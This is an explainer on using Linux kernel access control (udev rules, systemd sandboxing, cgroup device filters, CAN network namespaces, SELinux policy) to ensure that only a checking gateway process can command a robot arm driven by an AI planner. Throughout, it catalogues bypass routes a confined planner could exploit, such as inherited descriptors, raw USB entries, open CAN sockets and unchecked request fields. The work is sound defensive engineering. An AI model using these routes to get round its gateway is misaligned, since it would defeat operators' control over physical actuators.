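# Restricting which processes can command AI actuators with kernel access control and seccomp

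## Processes, device files and the claim that only one process can act

Kernel access control is the part of an operating system that decides which running programs may use which files, devices and network connections. Its main ideas come from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, where people who did not trust one another ran programs on the same machine. It can also limit what an AI system can do. A model on its own only produces output. Another component, called an executor, acts on that output, for example by turning a motor or deleting a file. Executors include a motor controller behind a driver, a shell that runs typed commands, and a client that sends data over a network.

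An administrator can configure the kernel so that only one process, the gateway, can command the executors, and can write the gateway so that it checks each request first. The planner, which is the process that runs the model or follows its output, can then only send requests to the gateway. The sole-pathway claim is that no process except the gateway can cause an executor to act. This claim is hard to establish because one forgotten route makes it false.

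### How a command reaches a motor

A process is a running program, the memory it uses, and the kernel's record of the user account it runs under and everything it has open. The kernel is the program that controls the hardware directly, and circuitry in the processor separates it from processes. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest form of this separation. One register holds the range of memory that the current program may touch, and one bit records whether the privileged program, which the paper calls the "supervisor", is running. An ordinary program cannot change the register, and it can switch the bit on only through an operation that also jumps to an entry point fixed in advance inside the supervisor.

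A system call on a current machine is still a jump of this kind. The program passes the kernel the operation's number and arguments, and the kernel either carries out the operation or returns an error. Linux's seccomp filters restrict which system calls a process may make, which is useful because a process that makes none can do little except compute.

Unix-like systems such as Linux present most devices as files. An entry such as /dev/ttyUSB0 identifies the driver the kernel should call and stores no data itself. To turn one joint of a robot arm on a serial line, for example, a program first calls open with that path. The kernel checks the file's permissions against the account the process runs under and, if they allow access, returns a file descriptor, which the Linux manual's *open(2)* defines as a small non-negative integer that indexes the process's own table of open files. The program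 then calls write with this number and the bytes of the command. The kernel uses the number to find the open file and passes the bytes through the tty layer, the code shared by all serial lines, to the driver for the particular chip, which loads them into the hardware. The bytes travel over the cable to a small computer in the arm, which decodes them and sends current to the motor. For settings that can't be handled by reading and writing, such as the speed of the line, the program uses a separate system call, ioctl, with a command number specific to the device.

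The kernel does not decode the command at any point on this path. A one-degree correction and a full-speed swing are both short strings of bytes, so a permission that lets a process send one also lets it send the other. Kernel rules can control which process reaches the arm, but the design also needs a gateway that interprets the arm's protocol and checks whether each movement is acceptable.

Linux also checks ordinary file permissions only when a file is opened. According to the Linux manual, a program can create a file with read-only permissions and receive a writable descriptor from the same call, because the permissions govern only later attempts to open the file. Changing the permissions or removing the path afterwards does not affect a descriptor that already refers to the file, so any process that holds the descriptor still has access.

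Software executors also act through the kernel, but they use different system calls. A shell reads a line of text and starts other programs with execve. A network client opens a socket, which is an endpoint for communication, and sends data through the descriptor it gets back. In both cases, a request from an identifiable process reaches the kernel before anything happens outside that process. An arm has only one cable to guard, perhaps two, but a shell is just one of several ways a process can act on software. A process without a shell can still delete a file by making the deletion call directly, so taking the shell away restricts very little unless the rules also cover the files, programs and connections that a shell command would have touched.

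### A planner, a gateway and a logger

Consider a computer that controls one robot arm. The arm's motors take their commands from the serial port /dev/ttyUSB0, which is a USB adapter. A brake that holds the joints still takes its commands from a CAN bus, a kind of wiring common in cars and factory equipment, which appears in Linux as the network interface can0. Three processes run, each under its own user account:

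| Process | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Runs the model on camera images and instructions, and requests movements | A local socket to the gateway |
| Gateway | Checks each request against limits on position, speed and force, then commands the arm and the brake | The serial port and the CAN bus |
| Logger | Records bus traffic for later investigation | Frames from the CAN bus, to read only |

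The brake is harder to restrict because its CAN interface, can0, has no entry under /dev for an administrator to protect. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *SocketCAN* page, most older drivers offered a CAN controller as a device file that only one process could open at a time, and SocketCAN was designed to remove that limit. A program now opens a socket, binds it to can0, and reads and writes frames, and several programs can do so at once.

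The bus does not prevent the logger from commanding the brake either. Every frame goes to every device on the bus and carries no hardware addresses, only an identifier that by convention belongs to one sender. The sending program fills in that identifier, so the brake cannot distinguish the gateway's frames from the logger's. The logger opened its socket to listen, but it can also send through it. The table's "To read only" so far describes only the logger's source code, because nothing in the kernel enforces it.

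### Discretionary and mandatory rules

File permissions are the oldest kernel rules and the easiest to set. They are also discretionary, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as describing controls that an object's creator may change. On Unix-like systems, the file's owner can change them, and so can a program running under the owner's account. If a technician's account owns the serial port and the technician starts the planner from that account as a test, the planner can change the port's permissions even if they deny it access.

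Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty by asking whether someone named O'Hara has any way to reach a certain file. The answer depends not only on the file's permissions but also on whether O'Hara is allowed to change them, whether he is allowed to change who can change them, and so on.

Mandatory access control limits this regress. An administrator writes the rules, the kernel enforces them, and file owners cannot relax them. On Linux, an access must pass both the mandatory rules and the file permissions. If a mandatory rule confines the serial port to the gateway, a mistaken permission change on /dev/ttyUSB0 does not give other processes access. However, somebody has to write and maintain a policy for the whole machine, and the question of who may change it remains, though it now concerns the administrator's account.

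### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the conditions a set of rules must meet before anyone can rely on it. The report was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat it considered was a malicious user with a legitimate login who can write and run hostile programs. The planner is in much the same position, because it is authorized to run on the machine but nobody can be sure what it will attempt.

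Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a check on every reference that any program makes to any program, data or device, against a list of authorised references. A mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements:

- It must be tamperproof.
- Every reference must invoke it.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson added that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small. This condition applies to many real systems. Anderson applied it to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but input and output went through the supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The supervisor did not meet the requirements for being part of the security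 apparatus. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

The computer with the robot arm has two such monitors. The kernel checks which process reaches a device, and the gateway checks which commands go through. An engineer can keep the gateway small enough to review line by line, which is not feasible for a modern general-purpose kernel. But the gateway is an ordinary process and cannot force commands to pass through it. Only the kernel's rules can do that, so the gateway depends on the kernel.

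Anderson stated explicitly that the concept assumes reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and working hardware. No setting on the computer will stop a person who plugs a laptop into the CAN bus from releasing the brake.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned similar concerns into design principles, two of which apply directly to the arm. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the investigation afterwards. If only the gateway can command the brake and the brake releases unexpectedly, there is one program to audit. Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to suspend the rules.

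In discussing complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the remembered result must be updated whenever the authority changes. A file descriptor is such a remembered result. They also recognised that systems tolerate this because withdrawing access during use may badly disrupt the user. If a robot arm is halfway through a movement, the disruption could itself be dangerous.

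### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Separating the planner from the gateway has a well-documented precedent in OpenSSH, a widely used remote login server. Such a server needs administrator rights throughout a connection to sign with the machine's private key and create terminals for users. In the older design, the process with those rights also parsed whatever strangers sent over the network, so one exploitable bug could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

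In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split that process in two. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused account, with an empty directory as its entire file system. A privileged parent, the monitor, receives requests from the child over a pair of connected sockets and carries out the few operations that need special rights.

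The monitor keeps a table of the requests it will accept at each stage of the login. At the start, the child may request only the parameters for a key exchange and a signature. The monitor accepts password requests only after the server has confirmed the user name. If a request arrives out of turn, the monitor terminates. Most requests return only a result, so the child gets a signature but never sees the key. A kernel rule could not enforce these stages, because the kernel does not track whether a user has authenticated, just as it does not track where the arm is.

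Separating OpenSSH's privileged code from the rest altered about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, roughly 68 per cent of the code, counting libraries, ran without privilege. From this, Provos and colleagues inferred that two thirds of future programming errors would give an intruder no extra rights. They called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their case studies are better evidence. They examined known flaws in OpenSSH, including an integer overflow in the code that processes network packets and a bug in the separate compression library zlib, and found that the separation would have contained them. The zlib bug is the strongest example because no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory.

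The slowdown was negligible. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775, a difference smaller than the spread of the measurements. But the child and monitor exchanged little data, so a robot arm that needs a new command every millisecond would be a harder test.

The robot arm's design has the same structure as OpenSSH's, with the planner in place of the child and the gateway in place of the monitor. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) uses this structure for AI agents that run shell commands. When a user needs a terminal, OpenSSH's monitor opens it and passes the open descriptor to the child, which is reasonable because the user is entitled to the terminal. The same practice would not suit the robot arm, because a gateway that passed the planner a descriptor for the serial port would check one request and leave every later one unchecked.

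Provos and colleagues assumed that the kernel's system-call interface is sound. They also warned that an intruder who controls the child process can send malformed requests to look for a mistake in the monitor, so the interface between the two needs a careful audit.

### Five premises

The sole-pathway claim has to mean that no process can make an executor act except through a request that the gateway has checked and allowed. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a planner whose permitted request moves the arm has in a sense caused the movement.

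The claim that only one process can act is false if any process other than the gateway can make the arm move. Such a process could use its own handle (a descriptor or something equivalent), obtained either by opening the executor or from an earlier open. Without a handle, it could reach the machinery through some other object or through the gateway itself. The claim therefore depends on five premises, which are that each of these four routes is closed and that the rules in force are still the ones the administrator wrote. The example machine can fail any one of these premises while meeting the other four.

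1. No process other than the gateway can open an executor. The logger breaks this premise as soon as it opens a socket on can0, because the socket it listens with can also send the frame that releases the brake. The logger need not be hostile; a bug in it, or an intruder who takes it over, is enough.

2. No other process can obtain or keep a handle or memory mapping that is already open. (A mapping makes a device's registers, or a buffer that the driver reads, appear in a process's own memory, where the process can change them without further system calls.) Suppose a start-up script opens the serial port to see whether the arm responds, and then starts the planner. Linux by default keeps descriptors open when a process starts a new program, so the planner has a working line to the arm even though the permissions would refuse it the port. The remedy is the close-on-exec flag. In a script or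 program with several threads the flag belongs in the open call itself, because if it comes a moment later, as the Linux manual warns, another thread may start a program in between.

3. No second route produces the same effect. The arm's USB adapter appears in Linux twice, as the serial port and as a raw USB device with an entry of its own. A policy that restricts /dev/ttyUSB0 and leaves the raw entry open to other accounts has guarded one of two doors to the same cable. It has to name both.

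4. No request can lead the gateway to issue a forbidden command. Say the gateway checks the target position in each request and copies the speed across unread. The planner can then have the arm travel to a permitted place at a dangerous speed. Every kernel rule has held, and the command did come from the gateway.

5. No confined process can alter the kernel or the policy. Somebody runs the planner as administrator so that it can install software packages, and from then on it can rewrite the permissions, and perhaps the mandatory policy too, that kept it away from the arm. A flaw in the kernel could have the same result without anyone's misconfiguration.

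All five are negative statements, and Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a negative requirement is hard to prove because one has to show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which says that the rules should list what each process may do and refuse everything else, reduces this burden. A mistake in such a list tends to deny something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something and may go unnoticed for years. Such a policy would have closed the raw USB entry even if nobody had thought of it. It does not help with the speed field that the gateway never reads, and it does not settle the case of the logger, which belongs on the list because it needs the bus to do its job.

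## Deciding which processes can reach a device

An administrator would first protect the robot arm's serial port with file permissions, then with a restricted view of /dev and limits on device numbers. These controls have no effect on the brake, because it is on a CAN bus, which has no device file. The brake needs rules about sockets and network interfaces instead.

### Owner, group and mode

On a Debian system, a detailed listing of the arm's serial port typically looks like this:

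```
crw-rw---- 1 root dialout 188, 0 /dev/ttyUSB0
```

The c marks a character device, which handles a stream of bytes. The numbers 188 and 0 are its major and minor numbers, which identify the driver and the particular adapter. The remaining letters are the mode bits, which let the owner, root, and members of the group dialout read and write, and give everyone else no access. When a process opens the file, the kernel checks the owner, group and other classes in that order and applies only the bits of the first class that fits the process.

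Debian puts every serial port in the dialout group. Instructions for hobbyist circuit boards often include joining it, and a technician who once followed them is still a member years later. Membership belongs to the account, so every program the technician starts can open the arm's port, including a planner started from a terminal as a quick test. Membership also covers all serial ports, so a logger added to dialout to read a GPS receiver can open the arm's port too. Both cases break premise 1, that no process other than the gateway can open an executor. Removing an account from the group does not end this access immediately, because running processes keep the groups they received at login and pass them to the programs they start.

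The remedy is for the administrator to create an account for the gateway, here armgate, make it the only member of a group with the same name, and give the port to that group. Root should remain the port's owner. An owner can change the mode bits, so if the gateway owned the port, a bug in it could open the port to other accounts.

A change made by hand lasts only until someone reboots the machine or unplugs the adapter, since the kernel then creates the device file afresh. The lasting place for it is a rule for udev, the program that sets the owner, group and mode of each device file as the device appears. With example numbers for the adapter, the rules could be:

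```
SUBSYSTEM=="tty", KERNEL=="ttyUSB*|ttyACM*", GROUP="root", MODE="0600"
SUBSYSTEM=="tty", ATTRS{idVendor}=="0403", ATTRS{serial}=="ARM01", GROUP="armgate", MODE="0660", SYMLINK+="arm"
SUBSYSTEM=="usb", ENV{DEVTYPE}=="usb_device", ATTR{idVendor}=="0403", ATTR{serial}=="ARM01", GROUP="root", MODE="0600"
```

The middle rule assigns the arm's port to the gateway's group. It identifies the adapter by serial number because the name ttyUSB0 goes to whichever adapter the kernel finds first. The last rule closes the same adapter's raw USB entry, which vendors' software sometimes opens to every account. The first rule matters when a technician replaces the adapter, because the new one has a different serial number and the middle rule no longer matches. Without the first rule, the port would go back to the dialout group. With it, the gateway loses access to the arm, which somebody will notice. The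 rules must come after the distribution's own because later assignments override earlier ones.

Mode bits do not restrict root. ModemManager, which runs as root on many desktop installations, has historically opened newly attached serial ports and sent modem commands to check for a modem. Recent versions probe fewer ports. The arm would probably discard those bytes, but a process other than the gateway would still have sent them. A robot controller rarely needs ModemManager, and setting the udev property ID_MM_DEVICE_IGNORE stops it from probing a particular adapter.

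### A /dev without the arm in it

Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, one of which, CAP_MKNOD, lets a process create device files. A second file with the device numbers 188 and 0 would lead to the same adapter, regardless of the original file's mode bits. The planner should therefore lack this capability, and ideally it should have no device files to open.

A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own view of the file system. systemd, which starts services on most Linux distributions, creates such a view for any service whose configuration contains PrivateDevices=yes. According to Arch Linux's copy of the systemd manual, the service gets a new /dev that includes pseudo-devices such as /dev/null and /dev/random. The new /dev excludes disks and other physical devices, as well as /dev/mem and /dev/port, which give access to system memory and hardware ports. The setting also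 removes CAP_MKNOD and CAP_SYS_RAWIO, the capability for direct hardware access, and blocks a set of low-level input and output system calls.

The arm's port is then absent, so opening it fails as it would for any nonexistent file. The manual warns that a privileged process can undo such mounts, and recommends also removing the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability or blocking the mount calls. It also warns against relying on PrivateDevices alone, since some systems cannot create the namespace.

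Giving the planner its own root directory does not have the same effect. According to an older edition of systemd's manual, the MountAPIVFS= setting adds the usual system mounts to such a directory, including the host's complete /dev unless the service also enables PrivateDevices=.

PrivateDevices suits the planner and the logger, but not the gateway, which needs the serial port. A user on an openSUSE (2023) mailing list reported that the setting overrode an explicit permission for one device. This fits how the setting works, since it hides the device's file, which leaves permission to open the device of little use. For a service that needs only some devices, the manual suggests DeviceAllow=, which uses a separate kernel mechanism.

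### Checking device numbers

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel manages together. A new process starts in its parent process's group. In version 1 of cgroups, each group has a list of permitted devices. An entry such as "c 188:0 rw" permits reading and writing one character device, and adding m would also permit creating a device file for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Whitelist Controller* page states that the kernel enforces the list when a process opens or creates a device file, and that no group can have more access than its parent group.

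Version 2 has no such list. Its controller works through eBPF, a system for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, according to documentation posted to the kernel's mailing list (LKML, 2017). Gushchin's *bpf, cgroup* introduced the program type that the controller uses. The kernel tells the program the device's type and numbers, and whether the process is trying to read, write or create the device file. If the program returns 0, the attempt fails with a permission error (eBPF Docs, *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_DEVICE*).

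The program receives the device's numbers but not its path, so if it blocks access through one device file for the arm, it also blocks access through a second. The check applies even to processes running as root, as long as they stay in the group. A service running as root with write access to the cgroup file system might move itself to another group, but systemd's ProtectControlGroups= setting makes that file system read-only for the service.

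Administrators seldom write these programs themselves, because systemd generates them from two settings. DeviceAllow= lists devices. DevicePolicy= decides what happens to the rest, and systemd's manual on resource control gives it three values. With "strict", the service gets only the listed devices, and "closed" adds the standard pseudo-devices. The default, "auto", allows every device if the list is empty. In that case systemd does not even create a filter, as its source file *bpf devices* shows, so a service without device settings gets no protection from this mechanism. The gateway's configuration could read:

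```
[Service]
User=armgate
DevicePolicy=closed
DeviceAllow=/dev/arm rw
```

Since the filter matches device numbers, systemd has to convert the path to numbers when it starts the service. If someone unplugs the adapter and plugs it back in, the kernel may give it a new minor number, and the gateway cannot open it until systemd restarts the service. The entry `char-ttyUSB` avoids the restart by allowing all USB serial adapters, including any attached later. A gateway for one arm does not need access to all of them, so restarting the service seems better.

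| Control | What decides | When it applies | Descriptors already open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode bits | The process's account and groups, against the file's owner, group and mode | When a process opens the file; creating a device file requires CAP_MKNOD | Keep working |
| Private /dev | Whether the file exists in the process's view | When a process looks up the path | Keep working |
| cgroup device controller | The device's type and numbers, and the kind of access | When a process opens or creates a device file | Keep working |

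An administrator who tightens any of these controls on a running machine therefore has to restart every process that might hold a descriptor.

### A CAN bus has no device file

None of the three controls restricts access to the brake's interface, can0, because a process reaches it through a CAN-family socket, not a device file. Udev has no mode bits to set, a private /dev does not hide the interface, and the device controller never runs.

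Linux developers also deliberately chose not to reserve CAN sockets for privileged processes. An early version of the raw CAN protocol had a permission check because its sockets could bind to any network interface, which might have let an ordinary user read other people's internet traffic. After the developers limited the sockets to CAN interfaces, Thuermann (2007), in *CAN*, proposed removing the check. He argued that CAN is purely a broadcast network, so there is no private exchange between two stations to protect. He also argued that if CAN programs needed the capability CAP_NET_RAW, they could also eavesdrop on Ethernet and wireless interfaces. Paris, in *net*, later deleted the required-capability field from the kernel's CAN protocol definitions, noting that it had never been used.

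Thuermann's second argument still holds, and a gateway that only needs the brake should not receive CAP_NET_RAW. But his case for open access covers only who can read the traffic, and he does not address a local program that sends a frame to release a brake. Open access is convenient on a test bench where every user is an engineer, but on a machine with an untrusted planner it breaks premise 1 by default. If the administrator has protected only /dev, it also breaks premise 3, that no second route produces the same effect.

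IPAddressDeny=any blocks only a service's IPv4 and IPv6 traffic, so it does not stop CAN messages. The Linux kernel function that runs such packet filters does nothing for sockets of other families, and a later change by Crumrine kept that condition. SocketBindDeny= also covers only IPv4 and IPv6. Even a binding rule that covered CAN would not be enough, because a socket bound to all CAN interfaces can choose the outgoing interface each time it sends.

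RestrictNetworkInterfaces= takes interface names and would accept can0, but it may not stop CAN frames. If systemd implements it with the same packet filters, it has no effect on them. An administrator should test it with a real CAN socket before relying on it.

RestrictAddressFamilies= does cover the planner. It limits which socket families a service may create. Setting it to AF_UNIX restricts the planner to local sockets, which are enough to reach the gateway. An allow list is safer here than a ban on AF_CAN, because the ban would not stop a process with CAP_NET_RAW from sending frames through a packet socket, which belongs to another family.

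The setting checks only the socket system call. It does not block sockets that the process receives from elsewhere or creates through io_uring, a separate interface for submitting requests to the kernel. Because of io_uring, the manual recommends adding a system call filter. The setting also has no effect on some processor architectures, including 32-bit x86.

### Moving the bus out of reach

A network namespace is a separate set of network interfaces, and a process can use only the interfaces in its own namespace. With PrivateNetwork=yes, systemd starts a service in a new namespace that contains only the loopback interface, so the planner cannot access can0 or the internet. The planner can still connect to the gateway through a Unix socket that has a path in the file system, but not through one that has a Linux abstract name, because abstract names belong to the network namespace.

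This protects the bus only from services that have the setting. It is better to move can0 itself into a namespace, here named arm, and start the gateway there with NetworkNamespacePath=. No other process can then reach the bus, including programs installed later. This works because an interface belongs to one namespace at a time, and joining an existing namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which the planner does not have.

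Moving can0 also cuts off sockets that were already using it, which none of the controls on device files do. In the old namespace, the move has the same effect as removing the interface, so any socket already bound to can0 stops working. A socket created inside the arm namespace, however, belongs to it permanently. If the gateway's start-up script opens one there and passes it to another process, that process can send frames from any namespace.

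The bus can become available to other processes again if the namespace disappears. When the kernel destroys a namespace, it normally moves physical interfaces back to the initial one, where most processes run. CAN interfaces used to vanish instead, until a fix by Willi (2021), in *can*, made them return too. An administrator who relies on the namespace for protection now has to plan for this. The move takes the interface down, and bringing it up again requires the capability CAP_NET_ADMIN, so the brake is not immediately exposed. However, a start-up script or network manager that brings up any CAN interface it finds would expose it. The administrator should remove can0 from such configurations and keep the namespace alive while the gateway restarts.

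The logger still needs to receive frames without being able to send them. Allowing it AF_CAN and placing it in the arm namespace would let it do both. Hartkopp's *Fix and complete CAN namespace support* added vxcan, a driver that creates a pair of linked virtual interfaces, which can be in different namespaces. The same work also made can-gw, the kernel's router for CAN frames, usable in any namespace. One interface goes in the logger's namespace and the other stays in the arm namespace with can0. A single can-gw rule then copies frames from can0 towards the logger. Rules work in one direction, so without a second rule, frames from the logger reach the interface beside can0 but are not forwarded to can0. The gateway should bind its socket to can0 by name, because a socket bound to all CAN interfaces would also receive the logger's frames.

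Having the gateway send the logger a copy of every frame would be simpler, but an accident investigation would then depend on records from the program under suspicion. A second CAN adapter in listen-only mode avoids both problems, if the budget allows.

### Pins, shared buses and duplicate entries

Suppose the arm's builder also connected the motors' enable signal to one of the computer's GPIO pins, which software can switch on and off, and put the gripper on an I2C bus, a pair of wires shared by several chips.

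Linux presents a bank of pins as one device file, such as /dev/gpiochip0. A process allowed to use that file to blink a status light can also use it to enable the motors. While the gateway holds the enable pin, the kernel refuses other requests for it, but the pin becomes free if the gateway crashes. Many kernels also offer an older interface to the same pins through files under /sys/class/gpio. These are ordinary files with their own permissions, so neither PrivateDevices= nor the device controller affects them. ProtectKernelTunables= makes /sys read-only for a service, so the planner cannot control the pins through this interface.

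I2C permissions are also too coarse. The file /dev/i2c-1 stands for the whole bus, and a program selects a chip by its address after opening the file. If a temperature sensor and the gripper's motor driver share the bus, any process allowed to open it to read the temperature can also close the gripper. Mode bits and cgroup rules cannot separate the two chips, so either the sensor has to move to another bus or the gateway has to read it for the other processes. Some distributions also have gpio and i2c groups, which users join as casually as they join dialout.

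Duplicate entries for one controller can be hard to spot. If the boot options direct the system console to a serial port, kernel messages and anything written to /dev/console go out through that port, so a port that controls an arm should not be a console. Some CAN adapters are serial devices that use Linux's slcan driver, which is listed among the build options in a patch by Hartkopp (2017), in *can*. Such an adapter has a serial port in /dev as well as a CAN interface, and moving the interface into a namespace does not move the port. The links under /dev/serial/by-id need no separate rules, because they lead to a file that already has permissions.

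### Listing the routes

Administrators tend to write a rule for the device name they know, and the routes in these examples are easy to miss that way. It is safer to list every route to each executor before writing any rule, working from the hardware towards the software:

1. Follow the cable from the executor back to the computer, and note every controller and every other machine connected to it.
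2. For each controller, list what Linux exposes: device files, network interfaces, files under /sys and raw bus entries. The command `udevadm info --attribute-walk` prints the chain of devices behind a port, from the port to the adapter and the USB hub.
3. Ask what else has the same effect. A relay that cuts the arm's power also moves the arm if its joints sag, and a vendor's diagnostic service may accept movement commands over the network.
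4. Write down who can use each route now, including members of its group, services that run as root and processes that already have it open.
5. Decide who should be able to use it, and only then choose a control.

For the example machine, with the enable pin and the gripper added, the list might begin like this:

| Executor | Route | Who should have it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm motors | /dev/ttyUSB0 | Gateway | udev rule, DeviceAllow= |
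| Arm motors | Raw USB entry of the same adapter | Nobody | udev rule |
| Arm motors | System console on the serial port | Nobody | Boot options |
| Enable pin | /dev/gpiochip0 | Gateway | udev rule, DeviceAllow= |
| Enable pin | /sys/class/gpio | Nobody | File permissions, read-only /sys |
| Gripper | /dev/i2c-1 | Gateway | udev rule, DeviceAllow= |
| Brake | can0 | Gateway | Network namespace |
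| Brake | Copied frames through vxcan | Logger | One-way can-gw rule |
| Brake | Raw USB or serial entry of the CAN adapter | Nobody | udev rule |
| Brake | Another device wired to the bus | Nobody | A locked cabinet |

Software executors need the same treatment, and they have more routes to list. For a shell that can restart services, the routes include the service manager's socket, scheduled jobs and any configuration file that a privileged program reads. Few of these are devices, so the controls in the table cannot close most of these routes, and the administrator also needs rules that cover ordinary files and programs.

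## Mandatory access control policies

Linux enforces mandatory rules through a kernel component called a Linux Security Module (LSM). These rules can cover files, programs, sockets and devices. Most distributions use either SELinux, whose rules refer to labels, or AppArmor, whose rules refer to file paths. SELinux also lets an administrator state premise 1, that no process other than the gateway can open an executor, and have a compiler check every other rule against it.

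### Where the kernel calls a security module

The kernel's code contains calls, known as hooks, just before the points where it acts on an internal object such as a file, a process or a socket. At each hook the kernel runs a function that the module supplies, and the function either allows the operation or returns an error. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, set out the sequence for an open call:

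1. The kernel translates the path into an inode, its internal record of a file.
2. It checks for errors and then checks the ordinary file permissions.
3. It calls the module, which can examine the inode and the process that wants it.
4. If the module allows the access, the kernel goes on to use the inode.

A check at the start of the system call would have only the path that the program supplied, such as /dev/arm, and not the file it leads to. Another thread could change that path in the program's memory after the check but before the kernel used it. A check at the device itself would come too late. Wright, Cowan and colleagues explain in *Linux Security Module Framework* that the kernel has by then discarded other useful information, such as the path.

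Most security module hooks can only deny access that the kernel would otherwise allow. If the file permissions deny an access, the kernel returns an error without calling the module, so a mistake in the policy cannot give the planner access to a port that the file permissions deny it. But the module doesn't log the attempt either, so the planner may have tried to open the arm's port even if the SELinux log has no record of it.

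The kernel also has hooks for creating device files, for ioctl, for mapping a file into memory and for receiving a descriptor from another process. A module can check permission again at each read or write. SELinux does so if the process's label, the file's label or the policy has changed since the process opened the file. A stricter SELinux policy can therefore stop a process from using a descriptor it already holds, which changing the mode bits cannot do. It does not stop the process from accessing memory it has already mapped.

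Several security modules can run together. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, states that the kernel calls the modules' hooks in a configured order and lists the active modules in /sys/kernel/security/lsm. A machine might run SELinux alongside Landlock, which programs use to restrict themselves.

### Labels and allow rules

SELinux gives every process, file, socket and device a label, such as `system_u:object_r:arm_device_t:s0`. The label's four parts are a user, a role, a type and a range, according to Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS*. Type enforcement, the main part of SELinux, uses the type. The type of a process is also called its domain.

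An allow rule names a domain, a type, a class of object and a set of permissions:

```
allow armgate_t arm_device_t:chr_file { open read write };
```

This lets processes in the domain armgate_t open, read and write character devices of type arm_device_t. SELinux denies any access that no rule allows, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

The rule contains no account or path. If someone starts the planner as root and it enters the planner_t domain, it has only that domain's permissions, because SELinux checks the domain as well as root's usual powers. This is the main advantage over mode bits.

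GitHub's *Introduction to SELinux* (2023) describes three components. An object manager controls access to the resource, a security server in the kernel checks the policy to decide whether to allow access, and a cache stores recent decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered results like these. SELinux empties the cache when an administrator loads a new policy.

### How a process enters its domain

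A process normally stays in its parent's domain. It changes domain when it starts a new program, and Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Tutorials/How does a process get into a certain context* gives three conditions for this:

- The old domain may execute the program file.
- The file's type is an entry point for the new domain.
- The old domain may transition to the new one.

The second condition stops a process from entering the gateway's domain by running a program of its own choosing. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* illustrates this with the passwd command, which needs access to the file of encrypted passwords. In the example, only the passwd_t domain has that access, and the passwd program file is the domain's entry point. A user's shell can therefore start the command but cannot use its permissions for anything else.

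These conditions permit a transition, and a separate type_transition rule makes it happen automatically. The transition commonly fails when the planner is a Python program, as many are. A technician who types `python3 planner.py` executes the file python3, which has a general label, so no transition takes place and the planner runs in the technician's domain. An administrator can avoid this by giving the planner its own executable file or by naming the planner's label in systemd's SELinuxContext= setting.

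The other failure comes from no_new_privs, a flag that prevents a process from gaining rights when it starts a program. Several of systemd's restrictions can set it implicitly. SELinux then blocks an automatic transition unless the policy grants the nnp_transition permission or the new domain has no rights beyond the old one's. The program still starts, but in the service manager's domain, which has far more rights than the planner should have. Setting SELinuxContext= is safer here too, because the program does not start if SELinux blocks an explicit transition.

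### A policy for the robot arm

The following could be the core of a policy for the example machine. It leaves out role declarations, the planner's own transition, and routine permissions such as reading shared libraries.

```
# The serial port, and the same adapter's raw USB entry
type arm_device_t;
type arm_rawusb_t;

# Two domains, the gateway's program file and its socket file
type armgate_t, domain;
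type planner_t, domain;
type armgate_exec_t;
type armgate_run_t;

# The gateway's program starts in the gateway's domain
allow init_t armgate_exec_t:file { getattr open read execute map };
allow armgate_t armgate_exec_t:file { entrypoint getattr read execute map };
allow init_t armgate_t:process transition;
type_transition init_t armgate_exec_t:process armgate_t;

# The gateway commands the arm; the planner connects to the gateway
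allow armgate_t arm_device_t:chr_file { getattr open read write ioctl };
allow planner_t armgate_run_t:sock_file write;
allow planner_t armgate_t:unix_stream_socket connectto;

# udev labels the device files but cannot open them
allow udev_t { arm_device_t arm_rawusb_t }:chr_file
    { getattr setattr relabelfrom relabelto };

# Premise 1
neverallow ~armgate_t arm_device_t:chr_file
    { open read write append ioctl map };
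neverallow * arm_rawusb_t:chr_file
    { open read write append ioctl map };
neverallow ~udev_t { arm_device_t arm_rawusb_t }:chr_file relabelfrom;
```

In the first neverallow rule, ~armgate_t means every type except armgate_t. The second rule applies to the gateway as well, since nothing on the machine needs the raw USB entry. The third prohibits relabeling the port, because a process that could do so could then open the port under another type.

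A rule that named only the open permission would be too weak, because a process can receive a descriptor that another process opened, and SELinux then checks read or write instead. The Android Open Source Project relies on this distinction in its rules for files that belong to the command shell. Most domains may not open those files but may receive descriptors for them. The same arrangement for the arm could let other processes command it, so the rule lists every permission that could carry a command. SELinux can also restrict individual ioctl commands, which matters once the gateway itself needs limits.

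The port still needs its label. SELinux normally assigns labels by path when a device appears, but the name ttyUSB0 can go to a different adapter. The udev rule that already recognises the arm by serial number can also set the label, with `SECLABEL{selinux}="system_u:object_r:arm_device_t:s0"`. A relabelling tool that works from paths could later undo this, but the third neverallow rule denies such tools the permission they would need.

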